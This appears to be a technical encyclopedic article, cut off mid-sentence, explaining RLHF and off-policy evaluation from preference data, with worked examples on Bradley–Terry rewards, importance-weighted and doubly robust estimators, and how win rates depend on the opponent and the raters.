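# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and off-policy evaluation from preference data

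## What are reinforcement learning from human feedback and off-policy evaluation?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, most often a language model, using people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Off-policy evaluation uses statistical methods to estimate how well one decision rule would perform from records of what a different rule did. Companies use it to estimate what a new rule for choosing advertisements would earn before they show its choices to visitors, and medical researchers use related methods on past patients' records. The two subjects overlap because the outputs people compare in RLHF usually come from an earlier or a different model than the one being trained or evaluated with their judgements.

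### Policies, prompts and answers

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation. For a language model the situation is a prompt, $x$, and the action can be a whole answer, $y$, so that $\pi(y\mid x)$ stands for the probability that policy $\pi$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The model in fact writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens already in place:

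$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

When a whole answer counts as one action, generating text is a contextual bandit problem, in which the decision maker sees a context, picks one action, and observes the reward for that action only. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the example of online advertising, where the advertiser learns whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement shown but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. Similarly, a person's rating of one answer from a language model gives no direct information about the other answers the model might have written.

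The simplification leaves out long conversations and tool use, where an early action changes later situations. It also hides a difference in the number of possible actions. Dudík and colleagues assume a finite and "typically not too large" set of actions, whereas a prompt has too many possible answers to enumerate. This difference causes much of the practical difficulty in applying bandit methods to language models.

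### The RLHF pipeline

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the standard sequence. It begins with a model that has already gone through pre-training, which is practice at predicting the next token over a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune this model on demonstrations, meaning prompts paired with good answers from human experts or sometimes from a stronger model. This step, supervised fine-tuning, minimises

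$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

over the demonstrations, which amounts to making the expert's answers as probable as possible. The result is a competent imitator.

Next, the fine-tuned model generates two or more answers to each prompt in a set, and a person marks the better one. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer offers a polite apology and a new deadline, while the other advises saying that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. The record of the comparison holds the prompt, the winning answer $y_w$ and the losing answer $y_l$. It doesn't hold how much better the winning answer was, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a limitation of this format. The format is attractive because people find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer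 than to give each a well-calibrated score.

To turn such records into something a training algorithm can maximise, developers usually adopt the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

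Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a reward difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Choice theory justifies the formula by assuming that a rater perceives each answer's reward with independent random error drawn from a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve). The probability that $y$ looks better than $y'$ is then exactly the logistic expression above.

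It is still a strong assumption about people, because it forces preferences into a single consistent ranking. Zeng and colleagues construct an example in which no set of hidden rewards can reproduce the averaged preferences of three people, even though each person ranks the same three answers consistently. Two thirds of them prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first.

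A reward model is a function $r(x,y;\phi)$, typically itself a large neural network, whose parameters $\phi$ developers fit to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. That means choosing the parameters under which the observed choices were most probable, or equivalently minimising

$$\ell(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w;\phi)-r(x,y_l;\phi)\big)\Big]$$

If there are only two answers and A beat B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in reward is the one at which the logistic function equals 0.75, which is $\log 3\approx 1.10$. The comparisons don't determine the individual rewards. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit as well as scores of 101.10 and 100, because adding a constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The statistical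 survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the task as inferring a latent reward from noisy and possibly heterogeneous preferences.

In the last step developers adjust the policy so that its answers score well, while charging it for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the supervised fine-tuned model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y;\phi)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

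The KL penalty discourages the policy $\pi$ from moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, a policy tends to overfit the reward model and collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

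If the policy could take any form at all, this problem would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y;\phi)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy is the reference policy with its probabilities shifted towards answers with higher reward. In the example of A and B, suppose that the reference policy gives each answer with probability one half. With $\beta=1$, the reward difference of $\log 3$ turns even odds into odds of 3 to 1, so the trained policy gives A 75 per cent of the time. With $\beta=0.25$, the odds become 81 to 1, and the trained policy gives B only about 1 per cent of the time, even though raters chose B in a quarter of comparisons. If the reference policy never gives an answer, the trained policy never gives it either, whatever its reward.

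Nobody can compute that solution directly for a real language model, because it requires a sum over all possible answers. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead sample answers from the current policy, score them with the reward model, make the better-scoring ones slightly more probable, and repeat.

The method is well regarded largely because of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. People preferred its answers to those of much larger models that had only been prompted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against treating the three stages as a single pass, because developers keep updating the preference data, prompts and reward models in production. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses only a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand, from online RLHF, which collects more during training.

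Comparisons are now used for a narrower part of training than they once were. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a Chinese open-weight model family, describes RLHF as the traditional method for tasks that are hard to check this way. The report also describes a move away from reward models that output a single number. Instead, the policy network grades answers against written rubrics, using only a small set of human annotations. Other developers still use RLHF as a separate stage. NVIDIA applied it to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the larger of the two newer models also went through RLHF, while the smaller one had only supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement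 learning on checkable tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do for the company.

### Off-policy evaluation with numerical rewards

Off-policy evaluation is simplest to explain when each action earns a plain number, with no comparisons involved. The quantity of interest is a policy's value, the average reward it would earn:

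$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The data are $n$ records $(x_i,y_i,r_i)$ of a context, the action taken and the reward received. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) uses the now common names "logging policy" for the policy $\mu$ that chose the recorded actions and "target policy" for the policy $\pi$ whose value the analyst wants. The average logged reward would estimate that value if the two policies were the same, but when they differ, the records don't contain actions in the proportions $\pi$ would choose.

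In a simple example, one prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and users either give an answer a thumbs-up (reward 1) or don't (reward 0). The logging policy gave A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. In 100 records, A appeared 80 times and earned 8 thumbs-up, and B appeared 20 times and earned 6, so the average logged reward is 0.14. A developer wants to know the value of a target policy that gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. If we assume that the observed thumbs-up rates, 0.10 for A and 0.30 for B, are the true ones, we can check estimates against the target policy's true value, which is $0.2\times0.10+0.8\times0.30=0.26$.

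**The direct method** fits a model $\hat r(x,y)$ of the reward and averages its predictions over what the target policy would do:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,y)$$

With a perfect model this gives 0.26. But suppose the model, fitted to few examples of B, predicts 0.10 for A and only 0.20 for B. The estimate is then $0.2\times0.10+0.8\times0.20=0.18$. More records won't fix this error if the model's form can't fit the true values. Dudík and colleagues attribute the weakness to analysts typically fitting the model without regard to the target policy. The model may then be accurate for actions that the policy rarely takes but poor for those it takes often.

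**Importance weighting**, also known as inverse propensity scoring, needs no model of the reward. It multiplies each logged reward by the importance weight, the target policy's probability of the action divided by the logging policy's:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

In the example, a record of A has weight $0.2/0.8=0.25$ and a record of B has weight $0.8/0.2=4$. The estimate is $(8\times0.25+6\times4)/100=0.26$, which is correct. The drawback is high variance, because the estimate depends mostly on the 20 records of B. One more thumbs-up for B would have raised it by 0.04, sixteen times the effect of one more for A. The 100 weighted records are equivalent to about 31 unweighted ones under a common formula for effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares.

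Importance weighting also requires the logging probabilities. A company that runs the logging policy itself can record them at the time. Otherwise, someone has to estimate them, and errors in those probabilities make the final estimate wrong too. For example, an analyst who wrongly believed that the logging policy had chosen A and B with equal probability would use weights of 0.4 and 1.6 and get 0.128, which is lower than the plain average and less than half the true value.

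**The doubly robust estimator** starts from the direct method and adds a weighted correction for the errors that the model makes on the logged actions:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}=\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Statisticians had used the idea for decades on incomplete data, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied it to contextual bandits. The estimate is right if either the reward model or the weights are right. With the faulty reward model and the right weights, the direct part is 0.18. The model is right about A, so A needs no correction. For B it predicts 4 thumbs-up in 20 records where there were 6, so the correction adds the 2 missing thumbs-up at weight 4, which is $8/100=0.08$, and the total is 0.26. With a perfect reward model and the analyst's wrong weights, the direct part is already 0.26 and the corrections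 are zero, so the total is the same.

In practice the model and the weights are both usually somewhat wrong, and Dudík and colleagues focused their analysis on that case. Combining the faulty model with the wrong weights gives $0.18+1.6\times2/100=0.212$. This is closer to the true value of 0.26 than either the direct method (0.18) or importance weighting (0.128) with the same errors, though still well short of it. The remaining error of 0.048 is the product of the model's error on B (0.10), the proportion by which the weights fall short (60 per cent), and the target policy's probability of choosing B (0.8). Because the model and weight errors are multiplied together, they do little harm when both are small but can do a lot when both are large.

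All of this depends on a coverage condition. Importance weighting and its doubly robust relative need the logging policy to have had some chance of taking every action that the target policy might take:

$$\pi(y\mid x)>0\;\Longrightarrow\;\mu(y\mid x)>0$$

If the logging policy had never given B, the weight for B would require dividing by zero, and the data would contain no information about B's reward. The direct method would still produce an estimate, but the part for B would be extrapolated from A.

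For language models, the condition rules out almost nothing, because a model that samples from its full distribution gives every string of tokens some positive probability. The practical problem is how large the importance weights get. If a target policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 5 per cent more probable than the logging policy did, the product formula for answers gives the whole answer a weight of $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. A data set can satisfy the condition and still contain almost no answers like the ones the target policy produces.

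### Where the two meet

RLHF involves off-policy evaluation as soon as the policy starts to change. The reward model learns from comparisons of the supervised fine-tuned model's answers, but the training algorithm applies it to answers from a policy that moves further from that model at every step. The expected-reward term in the KL-penalised objective is a direct-method estimate of the current policy's value, because it averages a fitted model's predictions over the target policy's outputs. Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed zero, so only differences in estimated value between policies are meaningful. The standard objective has no weighted correction for the reward model's errors. Unlike an analyst evaluating one fixed policy, RLHF also searches for the policy with the highest estimate, which favours answers that the reward model overrates.

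Training can be called "on-policy" even when the human judgements behind the reward concern answers the policy did not produce. The training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning rather than a method that trains on stored pairs, so the reward acts on the policy's own answers, and in that sense the training is on-policy. But the scores come from a ready-made open reward model, which is based on human judgements of other answers. The recipe takes only the prompts from the comparison data set HH-RLHF and does not train on its answers or labels.

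Direct methods use logged data more simply. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the policy itself to logged comparisons, without a separate reward model or new answers during training. Zeng and colleagues warn that DPO's performance can suffer when the policy's answers drift away from those in the data set, or when the data set covers the possible answers poorly.

Researchers have also deliberately borrowed from off-policy evaluation to evaluate language models. After RLHF, developers often judge a model by its win rate, the probability that people (or another model acting as judge) prefer its answer to a named opponent's. Collecting new human comparisons for every new model is expensive. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) study whether old comparisons of another model's answers can be used instead. They adapt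 the direct method, importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator to preference data, which takes some care because a comparison involves at least two answers and gives no numerical reward for any of them.

### Logging policy, reference policy and opponent

This literature uses three policies besides the target policy. The logging policy generated the answers that people compared. Training penalises the target for diverging from the reference policy. The win rate measures how often the target's answers are preferred to those of the opponent policy. These three policies can differ, but papers often use a single symbol for them.

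Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, use one policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, for all three roles. It generates both answers in every logged pair, anchors the KL penalty, and serves as the opponent in what they call total preference, the probability that people prefer the target policy's answer to one from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This is convenient because every logged answer is also a sample from the opponent. Bhargava and colleagues merge two of the roles. Their KL penalty keeps the target policy close to the logging policy, and they use no outside opponent. They define a policy's value as the probability that people rank the first answer in its own list above the rest.

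*OTROPE* (2026), a paper on off-policy evaluation for language models, distinguishes the target model, the models that produced the logged answers, and the opponents. In one of its tests, the target is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the logged answers come from three Llama and Qwen models, and the opponents form a larger pool that includes GPT-4o and human writers. The roles still overlap in this test, since the three logging models are also in the opponent pool. They were included because the original data held too few examples of each pairing.

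An importance weight must have the logging policy's probability in its denominator. Using the reference policy's probability instead, when that policy did not write the answers, repeats the analyst's mistake in the example above, where using equal odds turned 0.26 into 0.128. A win rate also depends on the opponent. The true value of 0.843 that *OTROPE* gives for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is its win rate against that particular pool, and it would be lower against a stronger one.

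The KL divergence from the target policy to the reference policy is the average, over answers drawn from the target, of the logarithm of the target's probability divided by the reference's. If the reference policy is also the logging policy, this ratio is the importance weight, so the KL penalty that stabilizes training also holds down the weights and keeps the target near the data. If a different model wrote the logged answers, the penalty doesn't ensure either, because a policy can stay very close to its reference and still produce answers unlike any that people compared.

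The policy that produced the logged answers is often unknown. Xu and colleagues note that the answers may come from a different language model than the one being trained, or from a mixture of several. They estimate the policy by fine-tuning a model on the logged answers, so any errors in that estimate carry over into the importance weights.

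## What can comparisons reveal about how good a policy is?

When the evidence consists of comparisons, "how good a policy is" can mean two things. It can mean the policy's expected hidden reward, which is the value $V(\pi)$ from the previous section with the Bradley–Terry reward in place of an observed one. It can also mean the policy's win rate against a named opponent $\rho$:

$$W(\pi;\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\rho(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]$$

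Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible value for it. A win rate is an average of choice probabilities, which can be estimated directly from people's repeated choices. The win rate is therefore identifiable as long as the comparisons cover the pairs of answers that the two policies would produce and come from the people whose preferences matter. Identifying expected reward also requires a formula that turns choice probabilities into rewards and a zero point for those rewards.

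### Rewards have no fixed zero

The constant that leaves comparisons unchanged when added to every reward can differ from prompt to prompt. For any function $c(x)$ of the prompt,

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y)+c(x)]-[r(x,y')+c(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)$$

A reward model that gave 50 extra points to every answer about cooking would fit the data exactly as well as one that didn't. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measuring device.

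The shift changes a policy's value from $V(\pi)$ to $V(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_x[c(x)]$. The added term is the same for every policy that answers the same prompts, so the difference in value between two such policies stays fixed. But the term can differ between sets of prompts, which affects how a policy's averages on them compare. If a policy averages 2.0 on coding prompts and 0.5 on medical ones, it doesn't follow that the policy is better at coding, because another choice of $c(x)$ would fit the preference data equally well and make the medical average higher. For the same reason, a change in a policy's average reward after its users start asking different questions doesn't show that the policy got better or worse.

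The shift does not affect training. In the formula for the best KL-penalised policy, it multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, conclude that any reward function from the matching family will do for training. They also describe a common convention of shifting the scores so that logged answers average zero. A score of 1 then means one unit better than the logging policy's average answer, so the zero point depends on that policy.

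Comparisons can leave some score differences undetermined, even between answers to a single prompt. If raters compare answer A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, adding 10 to the scores of both C and D doesn't change the choices those scores predict in either comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the general point that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. A reward model with shared parameters will still score all four answers, but it extrapolates the gap between the pairs.

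An analyst can infer the size of a reward difference only because raters are inconsistent. If people always chose the answer with the higher reward, a gap of 3 and a gap of 5 would produce the same choices. Under Bradley–Terry, the worse answer wins 4.7 per cent of the time when the gap is 3 and 0.7 per cent when it is 5, so an analyst can tell them apart. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons of this kind determine rewards more precisely than noiseless ones. The result depends heavily on the noise having the assumed shape, and the inferred gaps will be wrong if the true curve isn't logistic.

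The Bradley–Terry model can at least be tested, because it requires log-odds to add up. If people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, then under the model they must prefer A to C with probability 0.778. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the full condition, which is that a reward that reproduces the choices exactly exists only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of answers. But passing the test doesn't show that the reward is what people value on reflection. Choices that reflect a systematic habit of picking concise answers or familiar formats also pass, and the fitted reward then includes that habit.

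### Fixing the zero with an anchor

One remedy is to give raters an extra option whose reward is zero by definition. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this for policies that act over several steps. At each step the rater picks one of three options: two from the data and a fixed one, $y_0$, with reward zero. If people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then

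$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{P(\text{choose }y)}{P(\text{choose }y_0)}$$

Setting the anchor's reward to zero removes the free constant, so an option that raters choose three times as often as the anchor has a reward of $\log 3\approx1.10$. The algorithm does this by subtracting the anchor's fitted score from all the others.

The method assumes that raters can choose the anchor, that they weigh it by the same rule as everything else, and that its value is the same wherever it appears. Li and colleagues liken choosing it to a rater making an error in earlier RLHF experiments. The analogy only weakly supports the assumption, because a rater who makes an error has not necessarily judged both alternatives to be worth less than zero.

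Letting the rater reject every answer provides a more natural anchor for language models. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, set the reward of rejection to zero, so a positive reward means people would accept an answer more often than reject it. In their tests on film reviews, a system that could decline to answer gave 70 per cent fewer unacceptable answers than one that always returned its highest-scoring candidate.

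Rho and Lee expect the threshold for rejection to vary with the prompt, because people tolerate small errors in a creative piece that they wouldn't accept in a factual answer. Their reward is therefore an answer's quality minus the threshold for that prompt. A poem and a tax answer that both score 1 exceed their thresholds by the same amount but may differ in quality. Averaging quality over different kinds of prompt still requires assuming that rejection has the same value on all of them.

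The anchor also works only if the data keep the true share of rejections. Suppose raters choose each of two answers 30 per cent of the time and reject both 40 per cent of the time. Each answer's reward is $\log(0.3/0.4)=-0.29$, so both are unacceptable. If a developer discards half of the rejections to balance the data, the estimate becomes $\log(0.3/0.2)=0.41$ and both answers look acceptable. According to Rho and Lee, annotators for the HelpSteer2-Preference data set could choose the label "neither response is valid", but the data set leaves out every example that received it.

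### When mean reward and win rate disagree

Suppose the opponent's answer always has reward 0. Policy P's answers always have reward 1. Half of policy Q's answers have reward 5 and the other half have reward −2. P's mean reward is 1 and its win rate is $\sigma(1)=0.731$. Q has a higher mean reward, 1.5, but a lower win rate, $\tfrac12[\sigma(5)+\sigma(-2)]=\tfrac12[0.993+0.119]=0.556$.

The two targets rank the policies differently because a win counts once, however large the margin. Moving from reward 1 to reward 5 raises the chance of winning by only 0.26, while dropping from 1 to −2 lowers it by 0.61. Which policy is better depends on what the developer cares about. Q's occasional excellent answers might suit a tool that drafts many ideas for a person to pick from, but most users of a customer-service assistant would be better off with P.

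Q's lead in mean reward is also the harder of the two results to establish. If its better answer had reward 3 instead of 5, Q's mean would fall to 0.5, below P's, but its win rate would fall by only 0.02. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to distinguish an answer that beats the opponent 99.3 per cent of the time from one that wins 95.3 per cent of the time, and assume that the logistic curve is accurate at such high win rates.

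Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, show how closely the two targets are related. Both average the same preference probabilities, but mean reward converts each probability to log-odds first:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{P(y\succ y')}{1-P(y\succ y')}\Big]=V(\pi)-V(\rho)\quad\text{under Bradley–Terry}$$

They argue that win rate, defined broadly to allow any increasing transformation of the probabilities, is the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone. Their proof assumes two requirements. With one prompt and one answer from each side, the score must rise with the probability of being preferred. The score must also be an average over prompts, the policy's answers and the opponent's answers, weighted by how likely each is. The second requirement excludes some reasonable measures, such as the share of prompts on which a policy wins more often than it loses.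 Because the result allows any increasing transformation, it gives no reason to prefer plain win rate to log-odds, so it can't settle whether P or Q is better.

Under Bradley–Terry, mean reward and win rate agree on the best possible policy, even when they rank other policies differently. An answer with a higher reward is more likely to beat any given rival, so choosing the highest-reward answer to each prompt maximises both measures, whoever the opponent is. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the two share an optimum if rewards are finite and the policy class contains a best policy. Xu and colleagues rely on the same fact when they train for win rate and compare the result with methods that maximise reward. In the example, a policy that always gave the reward-5 answer would rank first on both measures, with a mean of 5 and a win rate of 0.993. The shared optimum doesn't help a developer who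 can choose only between P and Q.

With a KL penalty, the two targets again lead to different policies. If $\beta=1$ and the reference policy gives the reward-5 and reward-1 answers equally often, maximising penalised reward makes the better answer $e^{4}\approx55$ times as probable as the other. Maximising penalised win rate against the reward-0 opponent makes it only $e^{0.26}\approx1.3$ times as probable. A smaller $\beta$ would make the second policy favour the better answer more strongly, but no single value makes the two policies match on every answer, because the win rate compresses large reward gaps more than small ones.

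### The choice of opponent and of people

A win rate assumes nothing about hidden rewards, but a different opponent can change which policy comes out ahead, as it does in the example:

| Opponent's reward | Win rate of P | Win rate of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.556 |
| 1 (P itself) | 0.500 | 0.515 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.444 |

Q narrowly beats P head to head, even though P does much better against the original opponent. Every choice here follows Bradley–Terry exactly, so a consistent ranking of answers does not guarantee a consistent ranking of the policies that mix them.

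Real evaluations are sensitive to the opponent too. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, ranked 22 language models on 750 prompts by their win rates against one fixed opponent, using each of the 22 as the opponent in turn. Language models acted as judges. With DeepSeek-V3 judging, the rank correlation with a full round robin ranged from 0.96 for a mid-table opponent, Gemma 3 27B, to 0.82 for OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set. Part of this drop reflects lost resolution rather than true reversals like the one in the table. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, and those prompts give no information about how the losers compare with one another. The researchers estimate that detecting a 55-to-45 advantage between two models would take 1,372 prompts with o3 as the opponent, nearly twice as many as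 the benchmark has.

A model's ranking also depends on who does the comparing. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models in conversation. They scored each model by its expected points in a round robin against the others, which is a win rate against the whole field. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

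Language produces larger gaps. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 votes from Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers to their own prompts. Grok-4 was among the top five of 52 models overall but came last in the ranking from votes in Afro-Asiatic languages. Besides differences in taste, this may reflect a model writing worse Arabic than English, or speakers of different languages asking different things. Participants in the study by Petrova and colleagues also chose their own topics, so some of the age gap may come from the prompts.

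Mean reward also depends on who made the comparisons, because the reward model learns from their choices. When groups disagree, the fitted reward is a compromise that may not match any group's preferences well.

### Ranking scores without Bradley–Terry

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, avoid assuming that hidden rewards exist. They start from the preference probabilities themselves. For $K$ models, let $p_{jk}(x)$ be the probability that people prefer model $j$'s answer to model $k$'s on prompt $x$, and let $p(x)$ be the full table of these probabilities. A "generalized average ranking score" is then

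$$\theta=\mathbb{E}_x\big[F(p(x))\big]$$

where $F$ is any known function that turns the table into scores. The analyst picks $F$ and so decides openly what "better" means. The framework also allows ties as an outcome. Frauen and colleagues give three main examples:

- **The Borda score** is a model's average probability of beating each of the other models.
- **The Bradley–Terry projection** finds the scores whose differences come closest, in squared error, to the observed log-odds. It equals the usual Bradley–Terry scores if that model is true and remains well defined if it is false.
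- **Rank centrality** imagines a rater who keeps switching from the current model to another, favouring those that tend to beat it. A model's score is the share of time the rater spends on it in the long run.

With every pair included, the projection works out as a model's summed log-odds against the others, divided by $K$. The choice between it and the Borda score is therefore the choice between mean reward and win rate over again. Suppose that on one prompt model A beats C 99 per cent of the time but beats B only 45 per cent of the time, and B beats C 90 per cent of the time:

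| Model | Borda score | Bradley–Terry projection | Rank centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.720 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.725 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.055 | −2.26 | 0.09 |

The projection puts A well ahead because A is almost certain to beat C, while the other two scores put B narrowly first. Frauen and colleagues also found that the three scores ranked 20 models somewhat differently on real votes from Chatbot Arena (Arena's earlier name). The projection's ranking differed most from the published one, though nobody knows the true order.

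In simulations, an estimator based on the Bradley–Terry model was more accurate than one without that assumption when preferences followed Bradley–Terry, and less accurate when they didn't. The scores also depend on assumptions about which comparisons people made. Every pair of models must have some chance of being compared on every kind of prompt, and, given the prompt, whether a pair was compared must be unrelated to which answer people would have preferred.

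Under those conditions, Frauen and colleagues estimate the scores by fitting the preference probabilities and adding a weighted correction for errors in the fit, as the doubly robust estimator does. In simulations with 1,000 records, 95 per cent confidence intervals for the Borda scores contained the true value in 94 per cent of runs with the correction and 17 per cent without it. Each pair's weight is the inverse of its chance of being compared, so the weights become unstable for rarely compared pairs. That chance is zero for a new model that nobody has compared with anything, so the correction can't be used.

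## How can one policy's win rate be estimated from comparisons of another policy's answers?

People may already have compared answers similar to a new model's, even if nobody has compared the new model's own answers. An analyst can then weight the old comparisons according to the individual answers rather than the models that produced them. Xu and colleagues show how to do this for a simple design in which the logging policy $\mu$ independently generates both answers to a prompt. They estimate the target policy $\pi$'s win rate against $\mu$, written $W(\pi;\mu)$.

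Each record holds a prompt, two answers $y^{(1)}$ and $y^{(2)}$, and a label $z$, which is 1 if the person preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second. Let $g(y,y')$ be the true probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. This probability also depends on the prompt, which the formulas below omit for brevity. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* places this approach in a family of methods that use the comparisons themselves, rather than an underlying reward, as the basic signal.

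### A worked example

Suppose one prompt has three possible answers, and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that a person prefers one answer to another is then the first answer's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, where an answer's strength is the exponential of its reward.

| Answer | Logging probability | Target probability | Importance weight | Strength | Chance of beating an answer from the logging policy |
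|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.70 |

The last column averages over the opponent's answers. C beats A with probability 4/5 and B with probability 2/3, and a rater who sees two copies of C picks either with probability 1/2, so C's entry is $0.5\times0.8+0.3\times0.667+0.2\times0.5=0.70$. The target's true win rate is

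$$W(\pi;\mu)=0.2\times0.39+0.3\times0.55+0.5\times0.70=0.593$$

The logging policy's win rate against itself is exactly 0.5, whatever people prefer, because both answers come from the same policy. The analyst therefore has to estimate how far the target policy's win rate is above or below 0.5.

In 1,000 logged comparisons, we expect A to win 390 times and lose 610, B to win 330 and lose 270, and C to win 280 and lose 120. An A-against-A comparison counts as one win and one loss for A. The calculations below use these expected counts, so any error in an estimate comes from the method, not from chance.

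### The direct method

The direct method needs a fitted preference model $\hat g$. For each record, it predicts how often the target's answer would beat each of the two logged answers, and averages the predictions:

$$\hat W_{\mathrm{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,\,y_i^{(a)})\big]$$

Both logged answers are samples from the opponent, so each record supplies two answers to compare with the target's. The formula doesn't use the person's choice $z$ or the logging policy's probabilities, although the analyst may have used $z$ to fit $\hat g$. For a language model, the analyst approximates the average over $\pi$ by sampling new answers from the target.

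Under the true preference probabilities, the target beats A 70 per cent of the time, B 55 per cent and C 39 per cent. The logging policy gives those answers in proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the estimated win rate is 0.593. But a preference model that always predicts 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.5, however many comparisons the analyst has.

### Importance weighting uses each comparison twice

Importance weighting replaces the preference model with the logged choices. Start with the first answer in each pair and multiply its result $z$ by its weight $w(y^{(1)})=\pi(y^{(1)})/\mu(y^{(1)})$. On average this gives

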